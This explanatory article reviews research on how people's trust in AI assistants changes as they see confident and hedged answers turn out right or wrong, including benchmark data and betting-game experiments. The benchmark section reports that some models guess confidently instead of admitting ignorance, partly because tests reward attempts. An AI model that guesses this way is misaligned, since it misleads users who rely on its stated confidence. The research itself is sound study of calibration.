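# How trust in AI assistants that express uncertainty changes over repeated use

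## Trust, reliance and stated confidence

Some of the answers AI assistants give are wrong. To help people tell which, an assistant can attach a signal of confidence to an answer, such as the phrase "I'm not sure, but", a percentage, or a coloured bar beside the text. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers have run experiments on how people react to these signals, often in a single session. But someone who uses the same assistant every week can learn how reliable its signals are from how the answers turn out, and their trust can rise or fall accordingly.

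### Twenty questions

Suppose a woman renovating an old house asks an assistant twenty questions about plaster, wiring, paint and permits over two months. It answers fourteen without reservation and expresses uncertainty in the other six, as in "I'm not sure, but lime plaster probably needs about four weeks to dry." She acts on most of the answers. Later, a paint that the assistant recommended without reservation peels off the bathroom wall, and an electrician contradicts something she had read about fuse boxes. She checks all twenty answers and finds that four were wrong, one of the fourteen given without reservation and three of the six uncertain ones.

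A user's *trust* in an assistant is her attitude that she can depend on it, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Her *reliance* is whether she acts on its answers, for example by buying the paint it recommends. The two can differ. She might trust the assistant but still call an electrician because a mistake with a fuse box could burn the house down, or distrust it but follow its advice because the plaster is already mixed and will soon set. Experimenters therefore tend to measure both. In a common set-up, the judge–advisor paradigm, a participant receives advice and then submits her own final answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists the usual measures. For behaviour, experimenters count how often the participant agrees with the AI and how often her final answer is right. For attitude, they ask how confident she is in her own judgement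 and how much she trusts the system.

*Stated confidence* is how sure the assistant says it is, in words or as a number. A *hedge* is wording or a label showing the user that an answer may be wrong. Six of the twenty answers had a hedge.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often answers at that confidence are right. When a well-calibrated assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 are right. An assistant with only 70 right is overconfident, and one with 99 right is underconfident. The same test works at every confidence level. Phrases like "I'm not sure" are harder to check because they have no agreed percentage, but a user can still compare how often hedged and unhedged answers are right. In the renovator's case, 13 of 14 unhedged answers were right (93%), compared with 3 of 6 hedged ones (50%).

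A useful confidence signal must be well calibrated, but it must also discriminate, which means that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant that gets 80% of its answers right and labels every one "80% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help its user decide which answers to check.

Crossing right and wrong with confident and hedged gives four kinds of answer. The renovator's twenty fall into them like this:

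| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High stated confidence** | confident correct answer (13) | confident error (1) |
| **Low stated confidence** | hedged correct answer (3) | hedged error (3) |

The answer about the peeling paint was wrong but stated confidently, so nothing in it warned her, whereas the hedged errors came with a warning. Hedged correct answers are easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong, but if she had distrusted every hedged answer, she would have discarded three correct ones or paid someone to confirm them.

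Even a well-calibrated assistant makes confident errors. If each of the fourteen flat answers had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error among them is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. One ruined wall is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is overconfident, even if it feels like strong evidence to the user.

The assistant's *track record* is the sequence of answers, stated confidence and outcomes that she has seen. She learns the outcomes from *feedback*, which is information from outside the assistant about whether an answer was right, such as the electrician's correction. Her record of twenty answers is still short. Getting three of six hedged answers right is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval), so she can't yet tell whether the hedged answers are nearly worthless or nearly as good as the rest. Learning this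 takes even longer when an assistant rarely hedges.

Experience can change her beliefs in two separate ways. *Baseline trust* is how accurate she thinks the assistant is, regardless of the confidence it states. *Confidence sensitivity* is how much her belief in an answer changes with the stated confidence. Suppose that before the paint peeled she gave an unhedged answer a 95% chance of being right and a hedged one 65%. Afterwards she might lower both by fifteen points, to 80% and 50%, which reduces her baseline trust but leaves her sensitivity unchanged. Or she might decide that hedging is unrelated to accuracy and give every answer 80%, which leaves her baseline about the same but reduces her sensitivity to zero. A questionnaire item on overall trust could easily miss the second change.

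### What single sittings have established

On first contact, an answer's wording strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" suggests that designers who choose hedges by intuition may misjudge their effect.

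*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, and the impersonal one ("there is an uncertainty, but...") was less effective.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. Their experiments involved 301 people in the United States (UC Irvine, 2025). Each participant saw the model's answers to 40 exam-style questions and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. When the answers came with the model's default explanations, participants consistently overestimated its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's confidence and the model's the calibration gap.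 They also describe a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then rewrote the answers so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure the answer is A" through "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose with each step, and both gaps narrowed. Participants also had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the added length did not improve accuracy, so users may take length as a sign of confidence when none was intended.

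Displays of uncertainty do not always make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with answers the researchers had prepared in advance, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. The shaded words made participants agree with the AI more. The whole-answer score and the step-by-step scores did not raise agreement, and they lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. The step-by-step scores also led participants to check less on their own through web searches and links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly in part because the questions were hard.

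A single exposure cannot show how any of these reactions would develop with use. Learning is a change in how a person treats a signal after seeing outcomes, so an experimenter needs a judgement, then an outcome, then a second judgement of a comparable answer. To test whether a hedge loses its effect with repetition, the experimenter has to compare its effect on, say, the tenth appearance with its effect on the first. To study recovery, the experimenter has to measure trust at least three times: before an error, just after it, and again after a run of good answers. The last measurement is needed because low trust just after an error doesn't show whether or when trust will return.

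Adding questions to a single session isn't enough to show how trust changes with experience. Forty answers would be enough to show a trend, but Steyvers and colleagues compared wordings and lengths, not early answers with late ones. Villavicencio and colleagues shuffled their eight questions for each participant, which makes the comparison between displays fair but also spreads any effect of experience evenly across the questions, so it can't be seen in the averages.

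### Different assistants, different track records

What a user can learn also depends on which assistant she uses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 open-ended questions, and each model answers them once, without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Besides accuracy, the firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt). The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

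This rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November it was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, two newer OpenAI models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

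Argon answered about 48% of the test correctly. On twenty questions of that difficulty, its user would get nine or ten right answers, about ten partial answers or admissions of ignorance, and most likely no wrong answers (the expected number is 0.4). Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which together with its 50% rate implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Its user would get thirteen right answers, three or four wrong ones, and three or four that were partial or missing. This user gets more right answers than Argon's user does, but a full answer from Claude Opus 5.5 is right only about 79% of the time, against about 96% for Argon. Two people with the same temperament and the same questions would therefore have good reason to trust their assistants differently.

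These questions are hard, and everyday ones should produce fewer errors. The rate also depends on which questions are chosen. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for the same model in September, on an earlier version of the test that included questions the firm later removed as too easy. The formula has no term for stated confidence, so it cannot distinguish a confident error from a hedged one. The rate is evidence of how often a model ventures a wrong answer, but only indirect evidence of calibration.

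How much a model knows is a poor guide to how often it guesses. In the test's first results, reported in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had guessing rates of 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed guessing partly to developers scoring models with tests that reward right answers but don't penalize wrong ones, which encourages models to attempt every question.

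A track record can also go out of date. Using the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the rate from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, nine points above GPT-6 Astra's October figure. Someone who had spent the summer learning when to doubt the old model would have had to start again, and might not have noticed that anything had changed.

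Researchers who follow the same people over many answers, days or months can study how trust changes. They can test whether a hedge loses its effect as it becomes familiar, or gains effect as users learn how often hedged answers are wrong. They can also measure how much a confident error reduces trust, and whether it affects only later confident answers or everything the assistant says. Once trust has dropped, they can test whether a run of right answers restores it.

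## What one confident error costs

When the bathroom paint peels, the renovator learns that the assistant's answer was wrong and remembers that it expressed no doubt. An experimenter has to vary stated confidence and correctness separately to measure how much the missing doubt adds to the damage to her trust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month.

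Each participant studied a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as watering the plant every day or starting the drug at five times the correct dose. The answer came with one of six displays:

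- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons of sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt
- nothing at all

Participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot's responses, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). On the next screen, they saw whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

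### How far trust fell

Among the roughly 4,080 participants who had seen a signal of high or low confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer turned out right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out wrong. Correctness explained far more of the change than stated confidence did. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor accounts for after allowing for the other factors, was .456 for correctness and .004 for stated confidence. Participants at first trusted answers with plain labels slightly more than those with percentages, but the differences between display types disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

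Warren and colleagues also found that the effect of stated confidence depended on whether the answer was right. They show the four averages only in a chart, but the printed means and test statistics allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the groups were the same size and that confidence had a larger effect on wrong answers, which is how they interpret their result.

| Estimated change in trust | Answer turned out right | Answer turned out wrong |
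|---|---|---|
| **High stated confidence** | +0.43 | −1.52 |
| **Low stated confidence** | +0.48 | −1.32 |

Trust therefore fell about 0.2 points, or 13%, less after a hedged error than after a confident one. Even this may overstate the benefit of hedging, because it compares changes in trust, not final levels. Before learning the outcome, participants rated answers with a high-confidence signal as more accurate than answers with a low-confidence one (3.77 against 3.62, also on a five-point scale). If trust started with a similar gap, much of the extra fall after a confident error only closed that gap. Hedging would then have lowered trust before the outcome more than it protected trust afterwards.

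The eight AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed before the experiment expected a larger difference between underconfidence and overconfidence. Asked to imagine a confidence signal that didn't match the accuracy of the answer, they found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. A 17-year-old said of high confidence in a wrong answer, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Another interviewee said a low-confidence warning would at least have prepared him for the mistake. Researchers have also studied whether people are more forgiving of human witnesses' errors when the witnesses had expressed doubt.

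The experiment may have shown so little of this because the signals barely changed what participants expected. They thought a hedged answer was nearly as likely to be accurate as a confident one, so learning that it was wrong surprised them nearly as much. They could also hardly tell right answers from wrong ones on their own, rating the right ones 3.78 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. A stronger hedge, such as the phrase "I'm not sure, maybe it's" from *Relying on the Unreliable*, might reduce a later fall in trust much more.

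There are other reasons not to treat these numbers as the effect of an error in ordinary use. Participants judged a screenshot of someone else's conversation. They had not asked the question, and nothing happened to them if the answer was wrong. The final questions began by reminding them whether the response had been right, which was a strong cue to change their ratings. They also saw only one answer, so those who saw an error had no correct answers to weigh against it. After an error, participants rated their likelihood of using the chatbot at 1.76 out of 5, compared with 3.58 after a right answer, but the experiment did not test whether they would actually stop using it.

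### What an error should cost

A fall in trust three times the size of the rise may be an overreaction, depending on how much a user can reasonably infer from each outcome.

Suppose the renovator thinks her assistant's confident answers might be right 90% of the time, as stated, or only 60% of the time. A wrong answer has a 10% chance on the first view and a 40% chance on the second, so it favours the second by 4 to 1. A right answer has a 90% chance on the first view and a 60% chance on the second, so it favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. These ratios multiply with each answer, so three right answers favour the first view by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is not quite enough to cancel the error. A fourth raises that to about 5 to 1, which is more than enough.

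Let *p* be the stated rate of right answers and *q* the lower rate on the rival view. An error multiplies the odds in favour of the rival view by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), and a right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the stated rate by *p*/*q*. The number of right answers needed to cancel one error is the logarithm of the first ratio divided by the logarithm of the second.

| Stated rate | Rival view | An error favours the rival by | A right answer favours the stated rate by | Right answers that cancel one error |
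|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 40 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 60% | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 2 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 30% | 1.75 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.8 |

The top row shows that an assistant that claims 99% and gets one answer wrong has given its user ten times as much evidence against it as one that claimed 90%. The third row shows that when the rival view is close to the stated rate, an error is weaker evidence but takes more right answers to cancel, because each right answer is weaker evidence too. In the last row, where the assistant claims only 60%, a single right answer more than makes up for an error.

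If the renovator begins by thinking the 90% and 60% views equally likely, she expects the next confident answer to have a 75% chance of being right. That estimate should fall nine points to 66% after an error, but rise only three points to 78% after a right answer. Someone with consistent beliefs cannot expect the next outcome to change their estimate on average, because they should already have made any change they expected. A 75% chance of rising three points therefore has to balance a 25% chance of falling nine. The more reliable she thought the assistant was, the larger the drop after an error should be relative to the rise after a right answer.

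In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell 3.1 times as much as it rose, which is about what this rule gives for someone who expected the chatbot to be right three times out of four. The match may be partly luck, since a step on a trust scale is not a fixed number of percentage points. The ratio also can't show whether both changes were too large. But it means that losing trust faster than gaining it is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

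Participants' treatment of the hedge is harder to defend. Suppose the stated confidence is 60%, the rival view is 30%, and the two are equally likely at the start. An error should then lower the renovator's expectation from 45% to 41%, less than half the nine-point fall after a confident error. In the experiment, the fall after a hedged error was nearly nine-tenths of the fall after a confident one. The exact benchmark depends on the rival views chosen, but anyone who takes a hedge seriously should make a much larger allowance for it than participants did.

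A small change in belief can also justify a large change in behaviour. Suppose that acting on a right answer saves the renovator $20 and acting on a wrong one costs her $100. She should act only if the answer has more than an 83% chance of being right. If she put that chance at 85% before the paint peeled, she should now put it at about 77%, by the calculation above, and stop acting on such answers without checking them. Someone who saw only her behaviour might think she had lost all faith in the assistant.

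Her full record with the assistant is more reassuring, since thirteen of its fourteen confident answers were right. Together, the fourteen outcomes favour a 90% accuracy rate for confident answers over a 60% rate by about 49 to 1. But to reach that conclusion, she has to count the thirteen answers that caused no trouble.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people overreact comes from experiments with simpler forecasting tools. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when it had outperformed the human. The calculation above does not justify that choice, because an error is a reason to think less of an algorithm, not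 to prefer a forecaster with a worse record.

Later research has found that algorithm aversion is less general than its name suggests. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found in two experiments that its strength varied when people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) contrast it with findings of "algorithm appreciation", in which people favour algorithms over human judgement. They also note that much of the evidence comes from conventional tools that made simple recommendations.

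Feedback can build trust overall even though single errors reduce it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who learned the outcomes of their predictions came to trust an accurate AI system more over time. When they had trusted the system and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust and accuracy both dropped on the next task. These analyses were exploratory, but they show how users can hurt themselves by overreacting to bad advice and ignoring good advice that follows.

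Anthis and colleagues measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it make errors. Their 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Participants paid a randomly drawn price if their bid was at least that high, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

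At the success rates participants had just seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Four extra errors should have lowered bids by 20 cents but lowered them by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in the second stage, so doubts about their own skill could explain why bids were low overall, but they don't fully explain why the bids were so close together. If only 60% of their instructions had been good enough, the three values would have been 27, 21 and 15 cents, still a 12-cent spread. By this measure, people underreacted to additional errors. The experiment cannot measure how much the first error lowered bids, because every participant saw at least one.

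Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, since an easy failure is more surprising. Such a failure resembles a confident error because the user had reason to expect a correct answer. As with the confidence labels, the failure itself mattered more than how surprising it should have been. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

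### Early errors and late errors

If an assistant's accuracy doesn't change, the order of its right and wrong answers should not affect what a user ends up believing. Take the 90% and 60% views again, with ten right answers and one error. An error at the start lowers the renovator's expectation from 75% to 66%, and the ten right answers then raise it to 88%. If the ten right answers come first, they raise it to 89.5%, and the error then lowers it to the same 88%. The early error causes a much larger immediate drop, nine points instead of about one and a half. A user has reason to give recent answers more weight only if the assistant may have changed, for instance through an update.

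An experiment that measures trust only at the end tests something different from one that measures it throughout. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) measured trust at the end, using a questionnaire with a five-point scale. Their 364 participants played either a military operator or a social media moderator and reviewed 14 images that an AI system had classified, learning the correct classification after each one. The system stated its classifications without hedging and made at most one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. Other people had rated the severity of each false alarm in an earlier test.

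| Average trust at the end | Error on first image | Error at a random point | Error on last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe error** | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| **Minor error** | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors barely lowered trust, whenever they came. A severe error lowered it by about 0.4 points on the first image and 0.7 on the last, compared with the no-error group in the same row. The two no-error groups differed by 0.14, so gaps of that size could be noise. The significant contrasts were all in the military setting, where trust was lower after a late, severe error than after a minor error or none. Freel and colleagues do not list a significant direct contrast between a severe error at the start and one at the end. When they left out the no-error groups, the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors also weakened (p = .08).

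Freel and colleagues attribute the lower trust after late errors to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. They also note a simpler reason, which is that a system that errs on the first image has thirteen more chances to regain trust before the questionnaire, while one that errs on the last has none. A participant in the social media setting described changing their mind as the system got the later images right. A conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance also reports higher trust ratings when the error came early, but participants followed the AI's advice to the same degree in both conditions.

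Studies that follow people through a task give different results. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues conclude that a good start makes people more tolerant of an occasional error. In two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), an early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. Timing made no significant difference when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

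The calculation predicts a larger drop in trust after an early error, because a new user has little evidence to weigh against it. A persistent drop is harder to justify if the user goes on to see plenty of right answers. It may happen because people who stop relying on an assistant also stop paying attention to how it performs, or because trust in the system recovers more slowly than belief in its answers. PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, reported that when a language model answering trivia questions made an error, participants' trust in the model dropped at once and recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable each answer was.

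First impressions can matter only if the user notices that an answer is wrong. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals with labels from a simulated classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong, but participants weren't told which. Half of them saw all the right labels first, and half saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the participants had studied entomology for at least a year at university, and the others knew little about it.

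Among the novices, it made no significant difference whether the right or wrong labels came first. They trusted the classifier either way and overestimated its accuracy, because they couldn't recognize its mistakes. Participants with training who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust, and it stayed low. Only 8 of these 27 described even a slight rise in trust, although the last 19 labels were all correct. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. A run of 21 errors is a much worse start than one confident mistake, but the result shows that a bad start can damage experts' trust more than novices', since experts see errors that novices miss.

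A bad first experience with an AI system need not damage trust permanently if people return to it later. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements and earned a small bonus for a correct choice. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion and check it against the requirements themselves. The system's suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect within a session, and each of eight groups received a different sequence of good and bad sessions.

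When only one session was good, trust averaged over the week was higher if that session came first than if it came last (p = .013). An early gain in trust can raise this average even if trust later falls, so the average doesn't measure final trust. Trust fell significantly whenever a bad session followed a good one. With two good sessions and one bad, the order made no significant difference to the average.

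The group that had a bad session followed by two good ones came closest to what the renovator would have experienced if her assistant had failed her at the start. Their trust rose after the second session and again after the third, and their reliance changed even more. Among those who opened the system's suggestion, the share who submitted it as their answer rose from 7% on the first search to 72% on the last, four days later.

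## A betting game with a run of confident errors

Warren and colleagues showed each participant a single answer. To find out how many confident errors it takes to lower trust, and whether trust then returns, researchers need to show people a long series of answers with errors at known points. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment, in which 297 people each judged 60 answers from a simulated AI.

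### The rules of the game

In each round, participants saw a question, the AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether it was. They won the amount they bet if their judgement was correct and lost it otherwise.

The questions were about things that don't exist, such as the main language of a region called Astrelia. The researchers had first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money. With invented questions, participants could rely only on the confidence figure and what they had seen so far.

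A computer drew the answers according to fixed rules:

| Kind of answer | How often right | Stated confidence if right | Stated confidence if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| **Confident error** | never | – | 70–100% |
| **Hedged correct answer** | always | 10–40% | – |

Every figure within a range was equally likely. For the calibrated answers, anything below 45% was therefore wrong, anything above 55% was right, and about two in three answers between 45% and 55% were right. A participant who accepted calibrated answers at 45% or above and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of them correctly, the best anyone could expect to do.

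These answers were also not calibrated in the usual sense, since an answer given at 60% confidence was always right. Dhuliawala and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.29% for the control group, which would be almost perfect. The rules imply an average gap of roughly 25 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, so the printed figure is probably a proportion, 0.29, with a stray percent sign. Still, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, which was what participants needed to win money.

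The researchers treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust, but a bet is an action, so it is closer to a measure of reliance. Participants are also betting on their own judgement, so someone who is sure that an answer is wrong can stake 10 cents on that. A high bet shows that the participant trusts the confidence figure as a guide, but not necessarily that they trust the answer.

### Five errors in a row

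The 39 people in the control group saw 60 calibrated answers. Another 30 people saw ten calibrated answers, then five confident errors, then 45 more calibrated answers. The 40 people in a third group saw five hedged correct answers in place of the errors.

The control group soon learned to raise its bets. The group with confident errors began the same way, but lost money during the run of errors and bet less from then on. The average bet was 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents after the confident errors, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance (p < .0001).

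Two groups of this size can differ because one happens to contain more cautious people. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also compared participants with their own earlier behaviour, using a method called interrupted time series analysis. They fitted this formula to the bets:

bet at answer *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × (1 if *t* is above 15, otherwise 0) + terms for earlier bets and earlier prediction errors + a random error

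Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the steady change from one answer to the next, and β₂ is a step up or down after the fifteenth answer, when the run of errors ends. The model includes terms for earlier bets and prediction errors because people's bets tend to resemble their recent ones. The estimate of β₂ was −1.4, so bets after the errors were 1.4 cents lower than expected from the participants' own level and trend.

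The formula can represent the drop in bets only as a single lasting step. If bets had slowly recovered, the recovery would have raised the estimated trend or shrunk the estimated step, and would not have appeared as a separate estimate. The 1.4 cents is therefore good evidence that bets dropped but poor evidence of how long the drop lasted.

Hedged correct answers also lowered bets compared with the control group (p < .001). They did so much less than confident errors, but reduced earnings almost as much. Participants gained an average of 5.2 cents per answer in the control group, 4.2 after the hedged correct answers and 4.0 after the confident errors. In the game, rejecting a right answer loses the same stake as accepting a wrong one. The difference between these mistakes would be larger for the renovator, because a needless call to an electrician costs less than a fire.

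The two runs differed in whether the AI was right, as well as in whether it was overconfident or underconfident. An AI that is right 70% of the time will give five right answers in a row about 17% of the time and five wrong answers only about 0.2% of the time. Participants who saw the confident errors therefore had reason to think both that the AI had become much less accurate and that its confidence figures had become misleading. Another group with five *hedged* errors would have shown how much of the damage came from the high confidence. Warren and colleagues made that comparison and found that correctness mattered far more.

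### From one error to nine

The researchers also varied the length of the run. The next table gives their results, with the number of people in each group added. Earnings are counted from the nineteenth answer onward.

| Confident errors | People | Total earned | Earned per answer | Step in bets (β₂) | Bet, to 40th answer | Judged correctly, to 40th | Bet, after 40th | Judged correctly, after 40th |
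|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 39 | 207¢ | 5.3¢ | – | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| **1** | 27 | 188¢ | 4.8¢ | −0.5 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| **3** | 39 | 193¢ | 5.0¢ | −0.8 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| **5** | 30 | 158¢ | 4.0¢ | −1.4 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| **7** | 30 | 147¢ | 3.7¢ | −1.2 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| **9** | 30 | 118¢ | 2.9¢ | −0.9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

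A single confident error had no statistically detectable effect on bets (p = .24), but it may well have lowered them slightly, by an amount too small to detect with 27 people, the smallest group. The estimated drop was 0.5 cents, over a third of the drop after five errors. People in this group also bet 0.4 cents less than the control group in both halves of the table, and they earned less per answer.

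The much larger experiment by Anthis and colleagues could detect effects of about that size. Every two additional failures lowered bids by around 5% of the reward, a small but statistically significant amount. In the betting game, half a cent is likewise 5% of the maximum stake. The two measures differ, but together they suggest that reliance declines gradually with each error, without a sharp drop after a particular number of errors.

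In the betting game, three errors were enough to clearly lower people's bets. The drop stopped growing after five errors and seemed to shrink to 0.9 cents after nine, though with about 30 people per group, that could easily be noise. Earnings kept falling, from 4.0 cents per answer after five errors to 2.9 after nine. Since bets were no lower after nine errors than after five, the further fall in earnings must have come from worse judgements.

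Some of these figures do not match those in the paper's text. The text gives an average of 78% correct judgements after five confident errors, where the table has 86% and then 90%. For the control group, the text has 89% and the table 92%. The average bets of 7 and 5 cents are rounded, so the gap looks like 2 cents, but in the table it is between 1.2 and 1.5 cents.

Earnings offer a rough check on the accuracy figures. If people bet the same amount whether or not they are right, their average gain is the bet times the difference between the shares of correct and incorrect judgements. A bet of 5 cents with 78% correct gives 5 × (0.78 − 0.22), or 2.8 cents, well below the reported 4.0. The table's figures give between 3.9 and 4.2 cents. The 78% may include the run of errors. Someone who misjudged all five and then judged 87% of the next 45 correctly would average 78%.

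### Knowing when the AI is right and betting on it

After five errors, people's judgements improved but their bets barely changed. They judged 86% of answers correctly up to the fortieth answer and 90% after it, close to the control group's 92%. Over the same two periods, their average bet went from 5.4 to 5.3 cents, while the control group's rose from 6.6 to 6.8.

Betting heavily on an answer takes willingness as well as the ability to judge it correctly. To judge answers correctly, a participant needs a rule such as "accept anything from about 45% up", which worked as well after the errors as before them. Betting heavily also requires believing that the rule will keep working. Someone who has just lost five bets in a row can know the rule and still suspect that another bad stretch is coming. The renovator may be in the same position if she can tell which of her assistant's answers are probably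 right but still pays someone to confirm them.

This reluctance accounted for most of what participants lost later in the game. By the same rough formula, after the fortieth answer a control participant could expect to earn about 5.7 cents per answer, and someone who had seen five errors about 4.2. Smaller bets accounted for about 1.2 cents of this 1.5-cent difference, and worse judgements for 0.3. Among participants who had seen nine errors, however, most of the shortfall until the fortieth answer came from misjudging answers, which suggests that a long enough run of errors made people doubt the rule itself.

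Even the control group bet too little to maximize its average winnings. When gains and losses are equal, anyone who is more than 50% sure of each judgement should expect to win the most by staking 10 cents every time. At 90% accuracy, betting 5.3 cents instead gives up nearly 4 cents per answer. The size of a bet therefore depends on how people feel about losing money as well as on what they believe.

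Psychologists sometimes use bets to measure confidence, but people's reactions to gains and losses can distort such measures, according to *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. In *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, people bet more after a losing streak, although their stated confidence did not rise. Participants in the AI game bet less after losing, so a general urge to win back losses can't explain the drop and may even have made it smaller.

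Participants could bet high without judging the answers well. In the released data, *trust intervention*, one control participant staked the full 10 cents on every answer from the seventh to at least the fifty-fifth. This person judged only 40 of the first 55 answers correctly (73%) and several times accepted answers with a stated confidence of around 30%. Measured by bets, their trust was near the maximum, but they were not making good use of the confidence figure.

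The researchers' predictive models supported the same conclusion. They trained the statistical models on data from most of the participants, then tested them on the rest by predicting whether each person would accept the answer and how much they would bet.

| Information given to the model | Accept or reject, predicted correctly | Average error in predicted bet |
|---|---|---|
| **None (same guess every time)** | 69.2% | 3.2¢ |
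| **Current stated confidence** | 81.8% | 2.9¢ |
| **Current confidence and a summary of the person's history** | 82.8% | 2.0¢ |
| **The whole sequence, read in order** | 85.0% | 1.8¢ |

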